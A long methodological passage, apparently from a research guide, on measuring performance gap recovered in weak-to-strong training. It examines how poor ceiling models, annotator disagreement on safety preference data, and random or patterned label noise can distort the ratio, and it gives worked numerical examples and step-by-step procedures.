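In the GSM8K rows, small differences in accuracy change the PGR a lot. In the last row, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is one percentage point, or about 13 of the 1,319 test problems. The student solved about 32 fewer problems than its supervisor, which gives a PGR of −2.4. When Guo and Yang gave more weight to the answers that the supervisor repeated most often, the student's accuracy rose to 0.124 and its PGR to 0.85.

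The first three ETHICS rows, by contrast, have good ceilings, so a poor ceiling can't explain why the students did 6 to 19 points worse than their supervisor on a moral task. The labels seem to be at least part of the reason. Guo and Yang asked the supervisor each question several times with the answer choices in a different order, and kept the half of the questions on which its answers were most consistent. With the same amount of training data, PGR rose to between 0.19 and 0.44. The students could evidently learn the task from weak labels when the least reliable ones were removed.

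### Recovery above 100%

A student can also beat its ceiling. Shi and colleagues report PGRs of up to 134% on maths problems. Their supervisor, a small chat model, answers each question ten times with step-by-step reasoning. The method keeps the most common answer and drops questions whose answers vary too much. The strong model trains on the rest and then answers the dropped questions itself. After a second round of filtering, the original strong model trains on both sets. The ceiling is the same strong model fine-tuned on the reference answers.

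On GSM8K, the Llama 3 student scored 81.5%, the ceiling 80.4% and the supervisor 74.8%, so PGR was 120.5%. The student beat the ceiling by 15 problems out of 1,319, which is within chance error.

Another PGR, 126.8%, came from DeepSeek models on 500 problems from the MATH dataset and was the highest among ten combinations of filtering thresholds. When Shi and colleagues scored all ten on the full set of 5,000 problems, the best combination's PGR fell to 107.2%, and the number of combinations at or above 100% fell from six to three. They attribute the lower PGRs to the supervisor's weaker score on the larger set. But most of the best combination's drop came from the student's lead over the ceiling, which shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8.

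Luck and selection probably explain much of the excess over 100%. Some of it may be real, because the ceiling was trained without the student's filtering and second round, and solutions written by a chat model may be easier to learn from than the dataset's reference solutions. If so, a PGR above 100% means the ceiling underestimates what the strong model can do.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, with supervisors of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a student trained with an auxiliary confidence loss had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1,537.5%. A gain of 1.23 points over the supervisor, divided by a gap of 0.08 points between supervisor and ceiling, would give exactly that figure. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, another method had a PGR of −1,315.4%.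 These PGRs are almost useless for judging the students, but they show that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the recorded preferences barely beat its much smaller supervisor, which points to contested labels or undertrained ceilings.

Le and colleagues also report the student's gain over its supervisor on datasets that neither model trained on, which can be measured without a ceiling. With their own training method, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, a set of helpfulness preferences, beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on the same dataset. It was 4.69 points ahead on UltraFeedback, another helpfulness set, and 2.61 points behind on Anthropic's. A ceiling's performance can also fail to carry over to other datasets, because a high score on its own test set may come partly from learning how one group of annotators chose or how one set of replies was written.

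Even a well-trained ceiling isn't a true upper limit, because the supervisor may know things that the strong model doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured this on 15 of the original benchmarks with 12 pairs of models. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student | 82.5% |
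| Ceiling trained on ground truth | 86.3% |
| Ceiling plus what only the supervisor knows | 89.2% |

PGR from these averages is 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one. To support the higher ceiling, the paper reports that students correctly answered 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the usual ceiling got wrong. It attributes these correct answers to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some may be due to chance, since a second ceiling trained with a different seed would also get some of those items right.

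The study also found that students gained less on tasks where their mistakes already resembled the supervisor's. The correlation was −0.85, and weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Low recovery may therefore mean that the supervisor had little to add, even when the ceiling is sound.

Researchers can also use a different kind of ceiling. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trains the ceiling by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, and trains the student on reasoning written by a weaker model. It calls its ratio Reasoning Gap Recovered and allows for students that exceed the ceiling. The formula is the same as PGR's, but a value of 0.5 means something different than it would with a fine-tuned ceiling.

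### Why a poor ceiling doesn't rule out salience

A concept that the strong model represents only faintly may be hard to learn from a limited number of correct labels. So if the model fails even with correct labels, that doesn't show that salience is irrelevant or that weak labels had nothing to do with the failure.

Suppose that most harmful replies in a training set are also short. A model that represents harm only weakly may learn to use length instead, and a small dataset contains few exceptions to correct it. A larger labeled dataset contains more exceptions, so the model has to learn a better cue.

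Low salience can therefore lower the scores of both the ceiling and the student. PGR could then be high, low or undefined, depending on which score falls more. The salience hypothesis would predict a poor ceiling for some safety traits, so a poor ceiling is not evidence against it.

The number of correct labels a strong model needs to reach a given accuracy is more informative than its ceiling score at a single training-set size. If a model needs 1,000 labels to reach 80% on sentiment but 16,000 to reach 80% on harmlessness, harmlessness may be a less salient concept to the model, but it may also have noisier labels or be a subtler task.

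A good ceiling also doesn't show that the task was salient to the strong model before training. Guo and Yang's ETHICS ceiling models were trained on 6,955 labelled examples, which may be enough to teach a model a distinction it barely represented beforehand. A good score from a short prompt is better evidence of salience.

### A procedure

1. Prompt the strong model before training it, once with no examples and once with five correctly labelled ones. If it does as well as the ceiling, the ceiling's training probably went wrong, and the higher score should be the reference. This also gives a useful baseline for the student. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than an untrained model of the same size.

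2. Tune the ceiling properly. Unlike the student, the ceiling may use ground truth, so a researcher can use correct labels on held-out items to choose its learning rate, training length and answer format. The ceiling should also get any extra training step that the student gets, apart from the weak labels.

3. Plot a learning curve by training the ceiling on a quarter, half and all of the labels, with at least three seeds at each size. If each doubling of the data adds a constant fraction r of what the previous doubling added, and the last one added d, then further doublings will add about d × r / (1 − r) in total. For scores of 0.64, 0.68 and 0.70, d is 0.02 and r is 0.5, so the curve is heading for about 0.72. With the supervisor at 0.60 and the student at 0.65, PGR would fall from 0.5 to 0.42.

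This estimate is very sensitive to noise. If the middle score were 0.67 instead of 0.68, r would be 1 and the formula would give no limit. Averaging over seeds helps, but when the curve is still climbing steeply, saying that the ceiling is too low is safer than guessing where the curve will level off.

4. Test a stronger reference model, either by training a larger model on the same labels or by prompting a much more capable one. If it scores far above the ceiling, the task is learnable and the strong model or its training is the limit. If it scores about the same, the recorded labels are the likelier problem. A recent or private test set reduces the risk of pretraining leakage. Scoring the ceiling on a second dataset for the same trait shows whether it learned more than the habits of the first.

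5. Calculate PGR against every reference that uses the same strong model, and report the range. For a student that beat its supervisor, a higher ceiling can only reduce PGR, so a low figure will stay low. The score of a larger model shouldn't go into the ratio, because the student could never have reached it by training on better labels.

6. If the supervisor still matches or beats the ceiling, leave PGR out and report the three scores.

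## Measure how far annotators disagree on safety labels

Contested labels lower the ceiling's score. When two people label the same item differently, no model can match both, and a test set that stores only one person's label counts the other as a mistake. How much of a low recovery figure this could explain depends on how often annotators disagree, on which items, and why.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

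Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Two people who labelled at random would still agree on some items, and on far more when one label is common. Cohen's kappa takes out this chance agreement:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two annotators would agree if each kept their own proportion of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented datasets of 1,000 items, each labeled by two annotators.

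| | Balanced dataset | Imbalanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Items each annotator calls harmful | 500 | 100 |
| Both call it harmful | 450 | 50 |
| Both call it harmless | 450 | 850 |
| They disagree | 100 | 100 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the imbalanced dataset, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so a raw agreement of 0.90 is only 0.08 above chance. When one annotator labels an item harmful, the other agrees only half the time, compared with 90% of the time in the balanced dataset. Real data can be even more imbalanced. In ToxicChat, 7.1% of queries are toxic, and two people who each flagged a random 7.1% of queries would agree on 87% of them.

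Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction using disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the imbalanced dataset this is 1 − 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.44, the same as kappa. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on a rating scale it can count a small difference as less disagreement than a complete reversal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends scores of this kind over percentages: Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups who all label every item, and alpha for groups who don't. Many safety datasets need alpha, because only a few people from a large pool label each item.

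Dataset makers often publish only raw agreement percentages. For a choice between two replies, chance agreement is about 0.5, so kappa is roughly 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement as a fraction.

### Are safety labels noisier than others?

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, employed more than 70 crowdworkers, or paid annotators, to judge chatbot answers to provocative questions. The crowdworkers labelled each question and answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. A sibling project, *Safe RLHF* (2023), compared separate rankings of this kind with a single overall preference. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's preferences.)

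Anthropic's helpful and harmless data is one of the best-known collections of such preferences. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares the choices of the researchers who built it with those of their crowdworkers on about 320 test items.

For ordinary tasks, OpenAI published agreement rates on replies to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and on summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) reports a rate from an earlier summarisation project. The kappas in the table are calculated from the published rates.

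| Data | Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails | Which answer is safer | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | Which answer is more helpful | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Which answer is safer | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Which answer is more helpful | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Which answer is better overall | 61.7% | 0.23 |
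| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Preferred reply, researchers against crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's instruction data | Preferred reply | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| OpenAI's summaries | Preferred summary | 73% | 0.46 |
| Earlier summarisation project | Preferred summary, researchers only | 60% | 0.20 |

Annotators agree on safety preferences roughly 6 to 12 points less often than on OpenAI's instruction and summary data. But in both projects that measured safety and helpfulness separately, the same pool of annotators agreed on helpfulness only 1.5 to 2.5 points more often than on safety. Most of the gap between projects therefore seems to come from who the annotators were, what instructions they had and how similar the replies were. The 60% agreement on summaries shows that a task unrelated to safety can be just as noisy.

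Annotator disagreement is relevant to the original comparison, in which weak-to-strong training recovered less on reward modelling than on the benchmarks. People disagree more about preference data of any kind than about science exam questions with an answer key.

Agreement also depends on the label format. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed fairly well on whether an answer was safe but little better than chance on which of two answers was safer. They could see the safe and unsafe labels while ranking, and the rules put every safe answer above every unsafe one. Pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer should therefore have caused few disputes, which suggests that most of the disagreement came from pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers. A researcher could check this by measuring agreement on the mixed pairs separately.

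Anthropic's 63% is based on 320 items, so its standard error is nearly 3 points. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They had chosen crowdworkers for writing quality and had not filtered them by agreement.

The largest preference model, trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. That suggests some of the crowdworkers' errors were random and averaged out in training.

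*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a newer dataset from the BeaverTails group, reports agreement of 82% to 88% between GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality checkers, project managers and researchers, but this is not evidence that independent annotators would agree that often. The annotators could read GPT-4's suggested label and reasoning before choosing their own, and batches that did poorly in spot checks were relabelled. Both steps raise agreement whether or not the labels become more accurate. The paper also gives only one rate for each pair of groups, without separating safety labels from preferences, and doesn't report how often crowdworkers agreed with one another.

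### What Anthropic's labels record

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, relabel 720 items from the Anthropic data, half from the helpful part and half from the harmless part. Two annotators judged each item, choosing the better of two replies or neither. They made the same choice on 59% of items, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. The 59% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 63%, because with three options chance agreement was only about 36%. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably added to the disagreement.

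Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the roughly 13% of items with the widest disagreement, which raised kappa to 0.64, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But they used the same labels to choose those items and to measure agreement afterwards, so kappa was bound to rise. Only relabeling the remaining items could show that they are clean.

The same people also rated every reply by itself from 1 to 5. The preference implied by an annotator's two ratings matched that annotator's direct choice only 60% of the time. The sets of items that caused wide disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter. The researchers conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends mainly on how the question is asked. But with only two labels per item, chance partly determines whether annotators disagree on a borderline item, so the overlap could be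 small even if many items were ambiguous.

An audit of the harmless part raises a different problem. Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and marked the more harmful reply in each pair, with no definition of harm. The dataset records the other reply as the harmless choice. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, judged about 4,200 of these supposedly harmless choices by their content:

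- 11.8% were acceptable. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
- 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworker had passed them over only because the alternative was worse.

These figures aren't error rates, since a harmful reply can still be the less harmful of two, but they do change what a low PGR on this data could mean. Where both replies are harmful, the label depends on a judgement of degree, and a model could correctly identify both as harmful and still fail to predict the label. Where the recorded choice is a broken reply, a model can match the label by learning to prefer incoherent replies to fluent ones. The auditors classified the replies themselves, so another team might classify them differently, but the differences would have to be large to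 make most of the choices acceptable.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had scored the same exchange more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers judged that 25 of 44 such inconsistencies involved content that gave people no basis for a preference. Confusing tasks also cause errors. Anthropic's researchers noticed that some crowdworkers struggled to pick the least harmful reply while trying to provoke harmful ones, and often entered the wrong choice.

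Other items have more than one reasonable reading. A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive, and one annotator scored the same answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

Small changes in wording also affect people's judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two harm ratings were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. The rate ranged from 5% for a question about bank executives to 24% for a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. Because the study used only three pairs, which a single researcher judged equivalent, it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

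Careful people disagree consistently when guidelines are unclear or conflicting. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a system for judging content against a written safety policy, examined BeaverTails labels that changed under a different policy and found that most changed because the definitions differed. BeaverTails counts a harmful question with a safe refusal as safe, but many moderation policies count the question's intent as unsafe. A model trained under one definition and tested under the other would look bad at recognising harm even if it perfectly applied the definition it was trained on.

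People can also disagree because their values or experiences differ. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,000 harm ratings from 100 annotators on 150 prompts, chosen to include many that people dispute. Part of the disagreement was systematic, and annotators' traits, such as their education and experience of toxic content, helped to explain it. In the same data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent annotators were. Background therefore seems to affect what people judge harmful more than how consistently they judge it, so screening annotators by background wouldn't remove the inconsistent ones.

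| Cause | If the same person labels the item again | If more people label it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The label may change on any item | A majority emerges | More labels per item |
| Ambiguous item | The label may change, mostly on such items | The split remains | Drop the item or record the split |
| Unclear guidelines | The label usually stays the same | People split by how they read the instructions | Rewrite the instructions and relabel |
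| Differing values | The label usually stays the same | The split remains under clear instructions | Record who chose what |

### Noise or signal?

Many researchers treat disagreement as noise that hides one correct label, so they take a majority vote, have annotators discuss the item, or drop it as too hard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides evidence for this view. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as expected if individual labels contain random errors.

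Kraus and Kroll argue that whether disagreement between annotators is error depends on the task. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error. Identifying sexist language draws on people's beliefs and experience, so there may be no single correct label, and a majority vote discards the information in the spread of answers. Forcing agreement can also make labels worse. They cite researchers whose detailed rules for classifying violence on television produced high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime show, *Walker, Texas Ranger*. They also oppose keeping every label, because subjective tasks have careless errors too.

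Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both sides ask how to combine people's preferences without first checking that the responses are preferences at all. They add that ordinary statistical models of annotator error handle the inconsistency badly because the errors are biased in one direction.

PluriHarms splits its annotators by consistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix suggests a smaller effect. With five annotators sampled at a time, the majority label changed on 17 of 150 prompts when the researchers used only consistent annotators and on 11 when they used only inconsistent ones. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, which is close to the reported 18.6%, so filtering alone probably flipped about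 11% of labels.

Even 11% may be high for ordinary data, because PluriHarms over-represents disputed prompts and a sample of five people will sometimes flip a close vote by chance. The measure of consistency is also debatable, because it depends on how much an annotator's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme. A person who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can therefore look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

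Majority votes can fail even when every annotator is careful. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied safety data labelled by demographically diverse people. Existing ways of combining the labels did not remove the contradictions between them, and also erased differences linked to combinations of identities, such as gender and ethnicity together.

Annotators who are each consistent can still produce contradictory majority labels, as a standard example from voting theory shows. Suppose three annotators rank three replies from safest to least safe as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two annotators rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. No set of safety scores can match all three majority labels, so a reward model that scores each reply separately must get at least one wrong, however clearly it represents harm.

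Whether annotator disagreement is noise or reflects values, it weakens the case for blaming low recovery on salience, but the remedy differs. If disagreement is noise, more labels per item will produce a better test. If it reflects values, there may be no single trait to recover, and the student's failure to match one person's label is weak evidence about what the student represents.

### Estimating a flip rate

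The flip rate is the share of recorded labels that differ from the correct one, and it is the number needed to work out what noisy labels do to PGR. Researchers can estimate it without knowing any correct labels. If two annotators each err independently at a rate e on yes-or-no labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

raw agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for the error rate gives

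e = (1 − √(2 × raw agreement − 1)) / 2

By this formula, the BeaverTails agreement rates imply that about 10% of individual safe-or-unsafe labels and 27% of harmlessness preferences are wrong. The figure for OpenAI's summaries is 16%.

The formula assumes that every item is equally hard, so it underestimates the flip rate when some are harder. If annotators always get half of the items right and toss a coin on the other half, they agree on 75% of items. The formula then gives a flip rate of 15%, but the true rate is 25%. Shared mistakes also lower the estimate, because two people who misread the guidelines in the same way will agree on the wrong label. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. Where values differ and no label is correct, the formula measures how often a person departs from the majority, not how often they are wrong.

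To apply this to a dataset with a low PGR:

1. Draw a random sample of at least 400 test items and get two new labels for each, from people who can't see the recorded label or a model's suggestion. At 80% agreement, 400 items give a standard error of 2 points and a flip rate between about 9% and 14%. Some datasets already have repeated labels. The large version of BeaverTails averages 3.34 per item, while the small version has only one.

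2. Repeat some items for the same person, to separate carelessness from stable differences. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5% to 8% of each annotator's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. Judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats.

3. Estimate the flip rate of the recorded labels, which may be better or worse than the new ones. If the new annotators have an error rate e and disagree with the recorded labels at a rate d, the recorded labels' flip rate is (d − e) / (1 − 2e). For example, new annotators who agree with each other on 80% of items have an error rate of about 11%. If they disagree with the recorded labels on 30% of items, about 24% of the recorded labels are wrong.

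4. Get five labels each for a smaller sample, to see whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated on hard items. The table compares two datasets that both have a raw agreement of 75%.

| Split among five annotators | 15% error rate on every item | Half clear items, half coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 45% | 53% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 16% |
| 3 to 2 | 16% | 31% |

With five labels per item, many 3-to-2 splits and few 4-to-1 splits suggest a group of disputed items on which a majority vote won't help. Three yes-or-no labels per item aren't enough to detect this, because the share of unanimous items then follows directly from the raw agreement.

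5. Compare disagreement across kinds of item chosen in advance, such as jailbreaks, refusals of harmful questions, and pairs where both replies are unsafe. Check its direction as well, by counting how often new annotators change "harmful" to "harmless" and the reverse. If the rates are similar everywhere, the errors are close to random label noise. If they cluster on kinds of item that a model could recognise, or lean one way, the supervisor can learn the pattern and pass it on to the student as systematic label error.

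6. Where disagreement clusters, write clearer instructions for those items and collect fresh labels. If people now agree, the guidelines were at fault. If they still disagree and each person's repeated labels are stable, the likeliest cause is a difference in values, and the dataset should record the split instead of a single label.

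## Work out what noisy labels do to the ratio

Whether label noise could have caused a low PGR depends on where the wrong labels are and whether they follow a pattern, so a flip rate estimated from annotator agreement isn't enough to tell.

### Random errors in the test labels

Take a yes-or-no test set in which a share r of the recorded labels are wrong, at random. A model earns a point on an item if its answer and the label are both right, and also if they are both wrong. If its true accuracy is a, then

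recorded accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × r = (1 − 2r) × a + r

The same rule applies to all three models. Subtracting one score from another removes the added r, and dividing the gain by the gap removes the factor 1 − 2r, so PGR stays the same. If the true accuracies are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and a fifth of the labels are wrong, the recorded accuracies are 0.62, 0.68 and 0.74. The gain is then 0.06 and the gap is 0.12, so PGR is 0.5, the same as with the true accuracies.

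But the gap was 0.20 with correct labels, and a narrower gap makes the ratio less precise. The table gives the standard error of PGR for 1,000 test items, calculated with the variance formula for independent errors.

| Flip rate | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap | PGR | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
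| 20% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 27% | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

A flip rate of 20% about doubles the standard error compared with correct labels. Annotator agreement implies a flip rate of 27% for the harmlessness preferences in BeaverTails. At that rate, a measured PGR of 0.5 would have a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

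The formula slightly exaggerates the growth, because all three models answer the same items. A wrong label swaps right and wrong answers to that item for every model, so the item's contribution to the expression in Fieller's method changes sign but keeps its size. The chance error in that expression therefore doesn't grow. Only the gap shrinks, so the standard error of PGR rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2r), which is 1.67 at a flip rate of 20%. Recovering the original precision would take about 2.8 times as many test items.

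Random errors in the test labels can therefore make a PGR unreliable, but they don't systematically lower it. On reward modelling, Burns and colleagues found that PGR almost never exceeded 20%, across supervisors and students of many sizes. If the true value were 50%, random test errors would have pushed PGR above 50% about as often as below it. These errors are partly correlated across pairs of models scored on the same items, but that is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

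The rule also works backwards. Solving for a gives

a = (recorded accuracy − r) / (1 − 2r)

so a ceiling with a recorded accuracy of 0.74 and a flip rate of 20% has a true accuracy of 0.90. The ceiling only looks poor, and more training labels would improve it little.

The rule also implies that a perfect model would have a recorded accuracy of 1 − r, because it would be marked wrong on every mislabelled item. With 27% of labels wrong, a model should not score much above 73%. If the ceiling model scores 80%, either the estimated flip rate is too high or the model has learned to predict some of the errors, which means they aren't random.

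Label noise doesn't always have a single flip rate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) lists sources such as crowdworkers with different levels of expertise, rules of thumb and automated labelling systems. If items are assigned to annotators at random, differences in reliability don't affect PGR. For example, if people who are wrong 5% of the time label half of a test set and people who are wrong 35% label the other half, the result is the same on average as a flip rate of 20% throughout. But if the less reliable people label all the jailbreaks, the errors depend on the kind of item and the rule no longer holds.

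### When annotators mislabel one class more often

PGR computed from plain accuracy is unaffected by random label errors only if annotators mislabel both classes at the same rate. Annotators who skim a conversation may miss harmful items much more often than they flag harmless ones by mistake.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't have this problem. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved it for balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. Let α be the share of items recorded as harmful that are really harmless, and β the share recorded as harmless that are really harmful. Then

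recorded balanced error = (1 − α − β) × true balanced error + (α + β) / 2

AUROC follows the same rule. As long as α + β is below 1, label noise scales all three scores by the same factor and shifts them by the same amount, so PGR stays the same. Balanced error is essentially the only weighted sum of a classifier's two error rates that always follows such a rule.

The imbalanced test set from the discussion of class balance has 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful. Suppose annotators miss 30 of the harmful items at random and make no other mistakes, so only 3% of the labels are wrong.

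| Model | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, recorded labels | Balanced accuracy, correct labels | Balanced accuracy, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.895 | 0.901 | 0.675 | 0.669 |
| Student | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| Ceiling | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| **PGR** | **0.075** | **−0.94** | **0.675** | **0.675** |

The student catches 21 of the 30 overlooked items, and each is scored as a false alarm under the recorded labels. The supervisor catches only 12, so it loses less accuracy. In plain accuracy the student drops below its supervisor, and because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only 0.016, the PGR is −0.94. PGR in balanced accuracy doesn't change.

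The result requires that annotators overlook harmful items regardless of their content, but in practice they probably miss subtle ones more often. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers errors that depend on the item as well as its class. It shows that under a broad range of such errors, an item's probability of having a positive noisy label still ranks items in the correct order, so training for the best AUROC on noisy labels still leads to the best true ranking. This applies to the best possible model and doesn't guarantee that the relative gaps between three imperfect models' scores stay the same, so PGR can still change.

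### When the errors follow a pattern

If some items are more likely than others to have a wrong label, the recorded gain and gap become weighted averages. Each item's weight is 1 − 2r, where r is now the chance that this item's label is wrong. A reliably labelled item has weight 1, and an item labelled by coin toss has weight 0. An item whose label is certainly wrong has weight −1, so a model loses a point for answering it correctly.

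Uneven label errors can change PGR even when no model could learn them. Suppose half of the test items are clear and half are hard. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.98 on the clear half and 0.50, 0.68 and 0.82 on the hard half. Their overall accuracies are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, so PGR is 0.5. If annotators label the clear items correctly and toss a coin on the hard ones, all three models score 0.50 on the hard half. The recorded PGR then falls to 0.25, its value on the clear items alone, because the student's gains were mostly on the hard items and random labels can't measure them.

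Errors that a model can learn do more damage. Suppose annotators marked safe refusals as harmful whenever the refusals mentioned a dangerous subject, and such refusals make up 10% of both the training and test data. The ceiling learns the mistake because it trains on the recorded labels. The supervisor is too small to learn it and guesses on these refusals. The student never sees the recorded labels and judges most of these refusals correctly. The numbers in the table are invented.

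| Test items | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled 90% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mislabelled 10%, scored by the recorded labels | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Mislabelled 10%, scored by the truth | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| All items, scored by the recorded labels | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| All items, scored by the truth | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

PGR from the recorded labels = (0.74 − 0.68) / (0.90 − 0.68) = 0.27

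PGR from the truth = (0.80 − 0.68) / (0.82 − 0.68) = 0.86

The student has learned refusals better than the ceiling model has, but its recorded PGR of 0.27 suggests that it recovered little. It would be wrong to attribute the low PGR to poor salience.

The 0.86 in turn overstates the student's recovery, because it compares the student with a ceiling trained on noisy labels. If a ceiling trained on corrected labels scored 0.90 on every kind of item, the same student's PGR would be 0.12 / 0.22 = 0.55. Correcting the test labels is enough to calculate the 0.86, but calculating the 0.55 also requires correcting the training labels and training a new ceiling on them.

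The direction of the bias depends on which models learned the mistake. In the next table, a model that learned it matches 90% of the wrong labels. Without learning it, the supervisor matches 50%, the student 20% and the ceiling 10%.

| Models that learned the mistake | PGR from the recorded labels | PGR from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Supervisor and ceiling | 0.11 | 0.89 |
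| Student and ceiling | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 |

If the student picks up a slight bias in the weak labels and applies it consistently, it can learn the mistake more thoroughly than its supervisor, and the recorded PGR is then too high. When all three models have learned the mistake, they get the same items wrong and PGR doesn't change, although all three now judge refusals less accurately.

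It takes a fairly large amount of mislabelling to produce a very low PGR. If only the ceiling learns the mistake, a PGR of 0.5 falls to 0.38 when 5% of the items are mislabelled, 0.27 at 10%, and 0.10 at 19%. Estimated flip rates for preference data are often that high, but they count every kind of error, and only learnable errors have this effect. For label errors alone to reduce PGR to 0.10, most of them would have to follow a pattern that the ceiling learns and the student doesn't.

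A researcher can test for this by relabelling only the items on which the three models disagree, because the rest add nothing to the gain or the gap, whatever their labels. If the models agree on 600 of 1,000 items, relabelling the other 400 is enough to recalculate PGR in accuracy. The annotators should see neither the recorded labels nor the models' answers. Relabelling only the items the student got "wrong" would be a mistake, because it could raise the student's score but never lower it.

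### Random errors in the training labels

Recorded labels also train the supervisor and the ceiling. The student encounters their errors only through the supervisor's predictions.

With enough data, random errors in the training labels mostly cancel out. They cost information, which Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, express as an exchange rate between noisy and correct labels. For a balanced yes-or-no task with flip rate r, one noisy label carries this fraction of the information in a correct one:

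1 + r × log₂(r) + (1 − r) × log₂(1 − r)

That is 53% at a flip rate of 10%, 28% at 20% and 16% at 27%. By this measure, 4,000 preference pairs, the number Yao and colleagues used to train their ceilings, would be equivalent to about 2,100, 1,100 and 630 correctly labeled pairs. The conversion assumes that errors are independent, and it is only a rough guide to how a fine-tuned language model behaves.

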